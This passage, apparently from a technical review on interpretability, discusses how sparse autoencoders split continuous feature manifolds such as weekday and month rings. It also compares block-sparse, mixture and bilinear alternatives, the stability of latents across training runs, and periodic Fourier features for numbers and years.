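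Despite these differences, SAEs represent the manifold as a whole similarly. Individual decoder directions aligned only weakly across SAEs, but the latent values on points from one manifold aligned strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs preserve the shape but not the particular latents. That would explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries, since seven directions around a continuous circle work equally well after any rotation. This similarity is not very surprising, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve their shape in some form.

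Fragmentation also makes circuits harder to understand. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the many small pieces and their interactions as a "complexity tax" on an explanation. Rotating a circle is one operation, but describing the rotation with seven latents takes a separate rule for each latent.

### Could manifolds use up a growing dictionary?

Researchers usually make a dictionary larger in order to find rarer features. Michaud and colleagues ask whether the new latents might go to dividing up common manifolds instead. They treat training as a budgeting problem, assuming that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The SAE then minimizes

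p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it. The nᵢ must add up to the dictionary size N.

A discrete feature needs only one latent, and adding a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all features were discrete, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common ones. But adding latents can keep reducing the loss on a manifold, so a thousandth latent for a common manifold may reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

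Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on every manifold falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times larger would yield only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

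Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on α and β, which nobody has measured well. Michaud and colleagues found a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, by how often they fire. The frequency fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they inferred that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, which is the harmless case. They also give a more speculative range for α of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size, which would put hollow spheres in the harmful case.

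The shape of real features seems to matter more than either estimate. When the distance from the centre varied, both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Yet Dalili and Mahdavi's argument implies that an L1 penalty should reward further directions at every radius if λ is small enough.

The encoder may explain the discrepancy. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when the activation's projection onto the latent's reading vector exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose twelve latents each cover a 30° arc of a circle with radius 1. The threshold must then be cos 15°, or 0.97. At radius 2, the same latent fires over an arc of 122°, so about four latents respond to every point, and at radius 0.9 none of them fires. No fixed threshold can select a narrow range of angles at all radii. TopK keeps the k latents with the largest values, and doubling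 the radius does not change their order, so TopK SAEs might still tile features of this kind. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK SAEs.

If many latents tiled a low-dimensional manifold, most of them would have a neighbour with almost the same decoder direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but very few had a similarity close to 1. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE and found that the neighbour was always dead, so the two were not sharing a manifold. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters.

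This is some evidence against dense tiling, but it doesn't rule out moderate tiling. Neighbouring directions spaced evenly around a flat circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, and a manifold with more dimensions would need many more. Ripples in a curve would also move neighbouring directions further apart. Michaud and colleagues found more near-duplicate directions in an image model, but L1 does little to prevent an SAE from learning the same latent twice, so these may be copies of the same latent rather than tiles along a manifold. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds use up large numbers of latents in practice.

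### Grouping latents by when they fire

If an SAE has divided a manifold among its latents, researchers may be able to reconstruct it by studying which latents fire together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that latents for "some of" and "all of" can be active together in varying proportions. As the first weakens and the second strengthens, the text shifts from "many of" to "almost all of". Neither latent alone indicates the position on this scale. Clarke and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider joint firing when interpreting latents, especially in small SAEs.

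Raw counts of joint firing can be misleading, because some latents fire on almost everything and others fire together only because their topics do. Bhalla and colleagues try to correct for this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They discard the size of each latent value and set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active latents is then proportional to

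exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j are related once the states of all the other latents are known. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by e², or about 7.4. If it is −0.5, the odds fall by the same factor.

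Computing the probabilities exactly would mean summing over all 2⁵¹² possible patterns of 512 latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead use pseudo-likelihood, which predicts the state of each latent from the others and chooses the couplings that make these predictions best. *Sparsity-Constraint Optimization via Splicing Iteration* (2024) gives the main reasons for this approach: it is fast, it has no false optima, and with enough data it recovers the right couplings if most of them are zero.

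The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. Under compact capture, the latents fire together and their couplings are positive. Under shattering, one latent takes over from another and the couplings are negative. Dilution produces both signs, since latents for the same region fire together and latents for distant regions exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group by averaging the signs over all its pairs. An average near +1 in a small group indicates capture, one near −1 in a large group indicates shattering, and an intermediate average in a large group indicates dilution.

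That average is biased towards zero because the fitting procedure tends to produce couplings of exactly zero. Seven latents form 21 pairs. If the latents lay on a ring and only the seven neighbouring pairs had nonzero couplings, the average could not go below −0.33 even if all seven couplings were negative, and the group might count as diluted.

To form the groups, Bhalla and colleagues apply Louvain, an algorithm that divides a network into densely connected communities, to the absolute values of the couplings. They then check that a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group's latent values. On the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds well, and decoding from them recovered the shapes of all eight manifold types.

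### What the couplings can miss

The Ising model factors out only those indirect correlations that pass through other latents in the model, although Bhalla and colleagues say that it factors out indirect correlations by construction. *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (Nussbaum and Giesen, 2019) shows that unobserved variables create spurious couplings between observed ones. For example, if no latent represents schedules, latents for days and for room numbers may end up coupled because both are active in schedules. Nussbaum and Giesen propose separating out the part of the coupling matrix that a few hidden variables could produce. But a position on a manifold is itself a hidden variable that affects many latents, so this correction could remove the pattern that the researchers want to find.

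Negative couplings are especially hard to interpret in language. A Monday latent and a Tuesday latent may never fire on the same token, but the same is true of a Monday latent and a latent for "lamp", so mutual exclusion doesn't show that two latents belong to the same manifold. Mutual exclusion also takes a lot of text to detect. If two independent latents each fire on one token in a thousand, they will fire together about once in a million tokens, so finding no joint firing in a million tokens is almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

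TopK SAEs also violate a condition of the theorem that links zero couplings to independence, which requires every pattern of latents to have a nonzero probability. A TopK SAE with eight active latents never produces a pattern with seven or nine, so the state of any one latent follows from the states of all the others. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE, which makes the problem less severe because the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

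### Comparing ways to group latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two latents are related: cosine similarity between decoder directions, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, the correlation between latent values, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents fire together than chance would predict), and the Ising couplings. They took the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and checked whether each measure was high within these groups and low between them.

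The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not recover them. Conditional probability is simpler than the Ising model and did as well, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer the Ising model.

The evidence against cosine similarity is weak. It comes from only nine latents (nine pairs within groups and 27 between them) in a single layer of one model. The researchers also appear to have chosen the latents by their greedy procedure, which favours dissimilar directions because each new direction explains what the previous ones have left over. For example, if seven day directions are evenly spaced on a flat ring and the procedure picks Monday first, it next picks Wednesday or Saturday (similarity to Monday −0.22) rather than Tuesday (0.62).

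Engels and colleagues' method links opposite sides of a ring through a chain of neighbouring days, and taking only three latents also removes that chain. A fair test would cluster the entire dictionary with each measure and compare how many known manifolds each recovered. Engels and colleagues found weekdays in two models using cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison shows that cosine similarity can fail for latents that belong together, but not how often that happens.

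Firing patterns and decoder directions are related. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents into large "lobes" by how often they fire together, then trained a classifier to predict each latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Of the measures of joint firing it compared, the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, gave the closest match between lobes and directions. But this result describes the layout of a whole dictionary, and directions that predict a latent's broad topic may not predict which curve it belongs to.

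Once a group of latents is known, its manifold can be drawn in different ways. Engels and colleagues decoded from only the latents in the group. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions. This is expected if the latents tile the manifold. If there are three latents and only one is active at a time, decoding puts every point on one of three spokes, while projection keeps the points between them. However, projection also picks up interference from any other feature that overlaps with that space.

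### A manifold of scientific uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and about 64 active per token. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew about from their prompts. It also found one they had not looked for, a manifold for uncertainty in scientific writing. Positions along this manifold correspond to how much measurement error or imprecision a text describes.

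This is the most promising result for the method, since SAEs are supposed to be good at finding unknown concepts, but it is still a hypothesis about what the model represents. Bhalla and colleagues do not report steering along this manifold or using it to change the model's stated confidence. Their list of recovered known groups also does not include weekdays, the standard example from cosine clustering. The scale is also much larger than in the benchmark, with about 537 million pairs among 32,768 latents compared with about 131,000 among 512.

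The paper describes grouping latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several regions or concepts blur the pattern of joint firing, and the groups are only as good as the underlying tiling. Compact capture and shattering both produce well-defined communities, but dilution does not, so the method needs the extra check on principal components. The paper found dilution in Llama, so the method is least reliable in the case where researchers most need it. Goodfire says that processing SAE directions after training is probably not the most efficient approach, and that it is working on architectures designed to find manifolds during training.

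## Autoencoders whose units are subspaces

An ordinary SAE limits how many latents can be active, and a circle needs several of them. One alternative is to group the decoder directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead. The coordinates within an active block can then take any values without counting further toward the limit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) notes that statisticians have selected variables in groups like this for decades.

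Suppose a block's two directions span the plane of a flat weekday ring, with Monday at angle 0. At intensity 2, Tuesday has coordinates (1.25, 1.56) and Friday has (−1.80, −0.87). Both vectors have length 2, which is the feature's strength, and the angle gives the day. A ReLU applied to each coordinate would set both of Friday's coordinates to zero, so block methods usually allow negative values and use the length to decide whether a block is on. Rotating both axes within the plane would change the coordinates but not the reconstruction, so a single coordinate has no meaning by itself.

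### The covering bound

Dalili and Mahdavi measure how inefficient single directions are for a feature that spans d dimensions. Let t be the length of the feature's contribution, ε the largest permitted error, and k the number of latents that may be active for this feature. If k is less than d, the number of decoder directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a feature with six dimensions, the bound grows as follows:

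| Active latents allowed (k) | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the permitted error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 6 | – | none: six directions suffice |

The proof compares areas on the sphere of radius t. Any k directions span a subspace, and the points on the sphere within ε of that subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). With N directions there are at most kN^k such bands. The bands can cover the feature only if N^k · (ε/t)^(d−k) is larger than some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

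The argument assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its d-dimensional subspace. A flat ring does this with d = 2, but a ring that ripples through six dimensions does not, because it is still a one-dimensional curve. For the rippling ring, halving the error with one active latent would take about twice as many directions, not 32 times as many. If the weekdays are seven discrete states, seven directions are enough for any permitted error. The bound is therefore much weaker for calendar features than the table suggests.

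Dalili and Mahdavi also tested the effect of k on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. When a TopK SAE could use 64 latents per activation, or 16 per feature on average, about 32 latents accounted for most of what it contributed to a 16-dimensional feature. When they halved the limit, that number rose to 647, and the variance explained within the feature's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. For four-dimensional features, the number was about eight in both cases, or two per dimension, as one would expect when latent values can't be negative. TopK SAEs thus kept features fairly compact as long as k was large enough.

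The earlier example, in which an L1 penalty rewarded adding a diagonal direction to two perpendicular ones, is a special case of a more general result. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the objective, which halves the squared error, the penalty leaves an error of λ in every coordinate that is active. If a new unit direction has coordinates c₁, c₂ and so on, its projection onto that error can be as large as

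λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

This is greater than λ for every direction that does not lie along an existing axis, so using a little of the new direction reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. They also show that slightly rotating a duplicate of an existing direction lowers the loss, so an SAE with spare latents could start splitting a feature without a large jump. However, the guaranteed gain is proportional to λ², so it may be very small when the penalty is weak.

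### How Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders work

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative is the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Each block i has an encoder matrix Eᵢ and a decoder matrix Dᵢ. The encoder computes r coordinates, pᵢ = Eᵢx. A rule called Top-s gating keeps the s blocks with the longest vectors pᵢ and sets the others to zero, and the decoder adds up Dᵢpᵢ for the blocks that remain. Training minimizes

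average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ ‖DᵢEᵢ‖∗

where the sum runs over all blocks. The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the block passes on each direction it handles. Penalizing the sum pushes weak directions towards zero, much as an L1 penalty does with weak latents. A block with room for eight dimensions can therefore learn to use fewer.

The penalty also discourages splitting a feature across blocks. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with λ = 0.1 and one active block, the best single block reproduces each point at 90% of its length, for a loss of 0.19 (0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty). If two blocks each took the half of the circle closest to their own axis, the loss would be about 0.33, because both would need to pass on both dimensions and each would incur the penalty. Without the penalty, two blocks spanning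 the same plane would do as well as one.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general result for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If a block has room for d dimensions and λ is positive but less than t²/d, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to the same block, whose subspace is exactly the feature's. The proof does not cover activations with several features, where the encoder must also choose the right blocks.

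With several features, Top-s gating could encourage merging. Two features that often occur on the same token take up two of the s places if they have separate blocks, but only one if they share a block. The theorem can't show when sharing a block would be better, because it covers only one feature.

They also argue that learning a subspace may need less data than learning many separate directions. This could save a lot of computation, since producing activations from Mistral 7B took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. But they compare a number of examples that is enough to find the subspace with the minimum needed to use every direction at least once, which is not the same as learning every direction. For a circle in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional space, with 10% error and 95% confidence, the formulas give about 615,000 examples for the subspace and 86 for the directions. The formulas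 would give subspaces an advantage only for features with many more dimensions.

### Months in Mistral and time words in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 month latents for Mistral 7B from Engels and colleagues' SAE, and twelve of these held 28% of the activation. The same analysis of SASA selected 8 blocks. Two of them contributed most around the month ring and held 67% of the selected blocks' total length. Within the larger of the two, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

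The comparison exaggerates the difference. If all contributed equally, two of eight blocks would hold 25% of the total, and twelve of 77 latents would hold 16%. The two blocks hold 2.7 times their even share, and the twelve latents hold 1.8 times theirs. The SAE also has twice as many directions as SASA, and about 285 are active on each token, compared with 80 in SASA. Still, one block does contain the whole ring, although a third of the response to months lies outside the two main blocks.

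A block in GPT-2 shows the opposite problem. Its six directions respond to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions in a PCA plot. By Engels and colleagues' definition, this is probably a mixture of several features, because a single token rarely names both a day and a month. The five strongest examples all contain weekdays, so someone who saw only those would probably call it a weekday block. Another block combines sports, championships and awards, which form three separate clusters. These blocks seem to correspond more to topics than to irreducible features.

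### Less absorption, at the cost of reconstruction

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. They trained all four types of autoencoder on GPT-2, each with 24,576 directions and about 120 active coordinates. The tests covered the first letters of words and ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries. A loss recovered of 100% means that GPT-2 predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0% means that it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero.

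| | Mean absorption, first letters | Mean absorption, concept families | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

SASA had the lowest absorption for concept families in all nine combinations of dictionary size and number of active coordinates, but for first letters in only four. The family test treats an entire block as one unit, so it cannot count one direction taking over from another in the same block. A single block covering the whole activation space would therefore have no absorption, even though it would explain nothing. Reducing each block from six directions to two raised SASA's family absorption to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka result, so most of the advantage comes from putting more directions into each unit.

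In another test, the researchers chose units that detect a family and trained a classifier to identify the family member from those units. The classifier reached 86.2% accuracy with one SASA block and 68.9% with up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. But a latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Monday fires on roughly a seventh of weekday names, so this rule would exclude all seven latents of an SAE that had learned one for each day. The result therefore shows that a block can identify a family and its members together, but not that ordinary SAEs lose the information.

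SASA's reconstructions recover 98.7% of the loss, leaving about three to four times as much unrecovered as those of the other autoencoders. With half the directions and only 30 active coordinates, SASA recovers 95.8%, compared with nearly 99% for the others. Descriptions written by a language model are also slightly worse at predicting when its blocks fire (83% accuracy, compared with 86–88% for latents). Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block containing several related values may be harder to describe in one phrase.

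The nuclear-norm penalty only partly adapts a block's size to the dimension of its feature. In a synthetic test with ten directions per block, the penalty reduced the average rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while the average for eight-dimensional features stayed near 8. A block's rank therefore does not reliably measure its feature's dimension.

### Block-sparse featurizers

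The loss in reconstruction is expected because SASA has far fewer combinations of active units to choose from. Specifying which 120 of 24,576 latents are active takes about 1,090 bits, while specifying 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 180. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire use this saving to argue for blocks. They count all the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, including those for the active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions usually did best.

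They call their autoencoders block-sparse featurizers and build three versions:

- The vanilla version keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. It is close to SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same matrix, up to a scale factor, for encoding and decoding.
- The group-lasso version penalizes the length of each block's coordinate vector and shrinks short vectors to zero.

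All three follow from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues used, plus the assumption that each manifold lies in a small flat subspace. Fel and colleagues prove that if each feature is present with a fixed probability and its coordinates are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball, the most probable explanation of an activation minimizes the squared error plus a penalty for each active block. But a uniform distribution over the ball makes the empty centre of the weekday ring as likely as the seven days, so a block can learn the plane that contains the ring without learning the ring itself. Fel and colleagues apply PCA to each block's contributions to see the shape.

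On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other known shapes, a single block explained 93–97% of the variance in one shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This is a good check that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the data came from the same model that motivated the method.

The closest parallel to a calendar circle comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with neurons that detect curves at different orientations. One block with 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range. As a curve rotated through 360°, one component of the block's contribution completed one cycle, another completed two, and a third completed three. These components accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The two-cycle component repeats every 180°, which explains why some neurons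 respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by 180°.

Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions, because the average stable rank of DINOv3 blocks stayed in that range even when each block had 16 directions. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. For the curve block, it would be about 3.4 if each wave split its variance evenly between two directions, but the first three waves alone need six dimensions. Stable rank can therefore be lower than the number of directions a concept needs.

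These experiments used only image models (InceptionV1, DINOv3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL). For language, the evidence for blocks comes from SASA's tests on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which did not measure description length. The preferred block size might also differ for language, since Fel and colleagues suggest that the dimensions they found reflect the three-dimensional scenes in photographs. In the group's blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also doubt that block sparsity suits every domain.

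### Mixtures of local regions

A mixture of factor analysers divides the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation around it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained such mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For region i, the model is

x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise

where μᵢ is the centre, the columns of Wᵢ are ten local directions, and z gives the position within the region. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model calculates the probability that each region produced it.

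A region for weekdays could use its centre to store what all the days have in common and its local directions to store the ring. This would work if the days stayed at a fixed distance from the origin, but if the whole pattern grew with intensity, as on a cone, the centre would have to move as well.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, while others covered a whole theme, such as films. A language model labelled 50 regions from each mixture. In these samples, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as the mixtures grew, but Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Several neighbouring regions often covered one broader concept, such as emotions, so using regions instead of directions as units did not eliminate tiling.

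Fel and colleagues object that a mixture assigns each activation to one region, even though an activation can be a sum of several features. The mixture's reconstruction is an average of the regions' contributions, weighted by probabilities that add up to 1. If one region represents weekdays and another represents legal language, giving each a probability of one half yields half of each contribution instead of their sum. On Fel and colleagues' synthetic sums, a mixture explained 38% of the variance per shape. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised this to 88%.

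That test assumes that activations are sums, so it can't show whether a mixture is the wrong model for Llama. Shafran and colleagues report that moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the models better than SAE latents did, and that their regions were better than SAEs at locating the parts of an activation that affect particular answers. Their largest mixture has 352,000 vectors, counting centres and local directions, so it is a much larger dictionary than most of the SAEs discussed here.

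Bilinear autoencoders, proposed by Dooms and Gauderis in 2025, change the formula for a latent instead of grouping directions. They build latents from products of two linear readings of an activation, so a latent can be a quadratic function. For a ring in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, a suitable function is

(e₁·x)² + (e₂·x)²

which has the same value at every point on a circle centred on the origin. A single latent could therefore detect a weekday without depending on which day it is, though further latents would have to identify the day. SASA's gate uses a similar quantity, because the squared length of a block's coordinates is also a quadratic function of the activation.

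### Assumptions about size, number and shape

All these methods need some assumptions about the features before training.

| Method | Size of a unit | Number active | Assumed shape | What it might merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | A chosen maximum, which the penalty can reduce | Fixed number of blocks, per token or on average | Flat subspace through the origin | Related concepts, or features that often occur together |
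| Block-sparse featurizer | Chosen in advance | Fixed number, or set by a penalty | Flat subspace through the origin | The same |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Ten local directions in Shafran and colleagues' models | One region behind each activation | Flat region around its own centre | A concept and whatever else varies with it |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Depends on the quadratic function | Depends on the sparsity rule | Surfaces that quadratic functions can describe | Different shapes with the same quadratic value |

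A feature has to be split between blocks if they are too small, while blocks that are too large have room for unrelated features. Larger blocks also mean fewer blocks per token when the number of active coordinates is limited. With 30 active coordinates, for example, SASA can use fifteen blocks of two directions or five blocks of six. The best size seems to depend on the kind of concept, since in a smaller GPT-2 dictionary the larger blocks reduced family absorption from 19.3% to 7.9% but raised first-letter absorption from 7.7% to 14.9%.

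The ripples in the month ring also take up dimensions. A small block would keep the ring and leave the ripples to other blocks, which might separate the approximate date from the finer information.

### Repeated training runs

Because directions can be rotated around a circle, two training runs might learn different latents but the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same activations in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens still left about 8% of latents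 unstable.

The unstable latents pointed in different directions in different runs, but each run's set covered much the same part of the activation space. The leading directions of the unstable set from one SAE explained the unstable sets from other SAEs nearly as well as those sets' own leading directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as different choices of axes within a shared subspace.

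But this shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, and about 1,600 latents span it. So finding it again in another run is weak evidence for small blocks of two or six directions. The unstable latents also respond mainly to word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns. They have little effect on reconstruction or next-word prediction, so they are not obviously pieces of features like the calendar circles.

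Gerasimov and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment that is closer to the case of a circle. They created 80 directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to one plane, then trained SAEs on sums of eight directions. The latents for the 80 unrestricted directions reappeared in almost every run, while those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself better than chance. This shows that a shared plane can make individual latents unstable, though the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

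The similarity threshold of 0.7 also hides some instability. If one run has seven evenly spaced directions on a flat ring and another has the same seven after a rotation, each direction is within 26° of one in the other run, a similarity of at least 0.90. The test would count all seven as stable, even though a latent that pointed at Tuesday in one run might point between two days in the other. Even four evenly spaced directions would give every direction in the plane a match. The 10% figure could therefore miss much of the rotation that circles allow between runs.

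More data also changes the latents, even after the reconstructions have almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. The reconstructions at 25 and 50 million tokens were already close to those of the 500-million-token version.

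Under a looser rule, which required only that a latent's encoder and decoder directions both match the same latent in the other dictionary, 66.6% of latents matched at 5 million tokens. Part of that agreement may come from shared starting weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

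Neither of these studies trained SAEs with blocks, so they don't show whether blocks are more reproducible than latents. Testing this directly would require training SASA several times and comparing the subspaces of individual blocks, ignoring rotations within them. If the month block kept its subspace but gained or lost weekdays between runs, the plane of the ring might be reproducible while the boundaries of the block were arbitrary.

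## Periodic features in the representation of numbers and years

The last digits of whole numbers repeat every ten, although the numbers themselves don't cycle as weekdays do. Gould and colleagues found some SAE latents for Pythia that followed this pattern. Other researchers have studied it without SAEs, using Fourier analysis to break a model's representation of the integers into waves. The two descriptions are closely related, even though a latent that is either on or off looks quite unlike a smooth wave.

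### The spectrum of a single latent

Suppose we record a latent's value f(n) on each integer n from 0 to N − 1. Its discrete Fourier transform is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ f(n) e^(−2πiνn)

for the frequencies ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. One can picture each term as an arrow of length f(n) that turns through a fraction ν of a full circle from one integer to the next. If f rises and falls with period 1/ν, the arrows tend to line up and their sum is long. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length |F(ν)|² is the power at that frequency. For an embedding or activation, researchers transform each coordinate separately and add up the powers.

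Now take a latent that has the value 1 on 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 996, and 0 on every other integer below 1,000. At ν = 1/10, the arrow makes one full turn between one active integer and the next, so all 100 arrows point the same way and the power is 100²/1,000 = 10. At ν = 2/10 it makes two full turns, at 3/10 three, and so on, and the power is 10 each time. At every other frequency except zero, the arrows cancel exactly. The spectrum therefore has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. (Frequencies above 1/2 only mirror those below.)

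One sharp latent needs all these waves because a single wave of period 10 would also be high at 5 and 7. Writing m for n − 6, the waves add up to

f(n) = (1 + 2 cos 36°m + 2 cos 72°m + 2 cos 108°m + 2 cos 144°m + cos 180°m) / 10

which is 1 at n = 6. At n = 7 the terms in the bracket are 1, 1.62, 0.62, −0.62, −1.62 and −1, and they sum to zero. A latent for numbers ending in 7 has exactly the same power spectrum. Only the directions of the summed arrows differ, and the power leaves those out.

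The spectrum of the model's own representation also depends on the decoder directions. An SAE might have ten latents, one for each last digit. If their decoder directions are perpendicular and the latents are equally strong, the reconstruction has the same five equal peaks. If the directions lie in order around a circle, the four faster waves cancel, leaving only the peak at period 10. Ten latents with five peaks each can therefore reconstruct a representation that has only one peak, so a latent's spectrum partly reflects how the SAE has divided the representation.

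### Last digits and decades

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such latents in representations of years. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 199 prompts, each consisting of "The date is" and a year, and plotted the ten most important latents from each of their SAEs. In most of the SAEs (they do not give a number), some latents depended on the last digit and fired every ten years, while others represented the decade.

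In an idealized version, a latent for the final digit 7 narrows the 199 years to about 20, and a latent for the 1980s narrows them to 10. Only 1987 activates both, so ten digit latents and about twenty decade latents can identify every year, whereas an SAE with one latent per year would need 199. The code is periodic because each digit latent activates every ten years, and it has two scales because the decade gives a coarse position that the digit refines.

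Digit and decade latents also occupy different parts of the spectrum. The Fourier transform of a decade latent, which fires on ten consecutive years, is zero at exactly the five periods where a digit latent peaks, and about 90% of the decade latent's power lies at periods longer than ten years. Bhalla and colleagues found that real latents are less clear-cut, with smooth, overlapping responses. They describe the years as a helix, which could keep 1989 next to 1990 even though both the last digit and the decade change.

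The tokenizer could explain this split more simply. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts long numbers into pieces of at most three digits, starting from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, which for a four-digit year is the last digit. A latent that fires every ten years may therefore be a latent for the token "7", and a decade latent may carry information from the token before it. This would still be a two-scale code, but the tokenizer would have created the division. The tokenizer cannot explain Gould and colleagues' latents in the same way, because their numbers were single tokens. Repeating the experiment on a model whose tokenizer keeps each year as one token would help separate the two explanations.

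### Fourier features in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed Fourier account of numbers in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers up to 260 in short English questions. The fine-tuned model reached 99.74% accuracy on held-out questions. GPT-2-XL has a single token for each number from 0 to 520, so they could apply a Fourier transform directly to the 521 number embeddings. The spectrum had outlying peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

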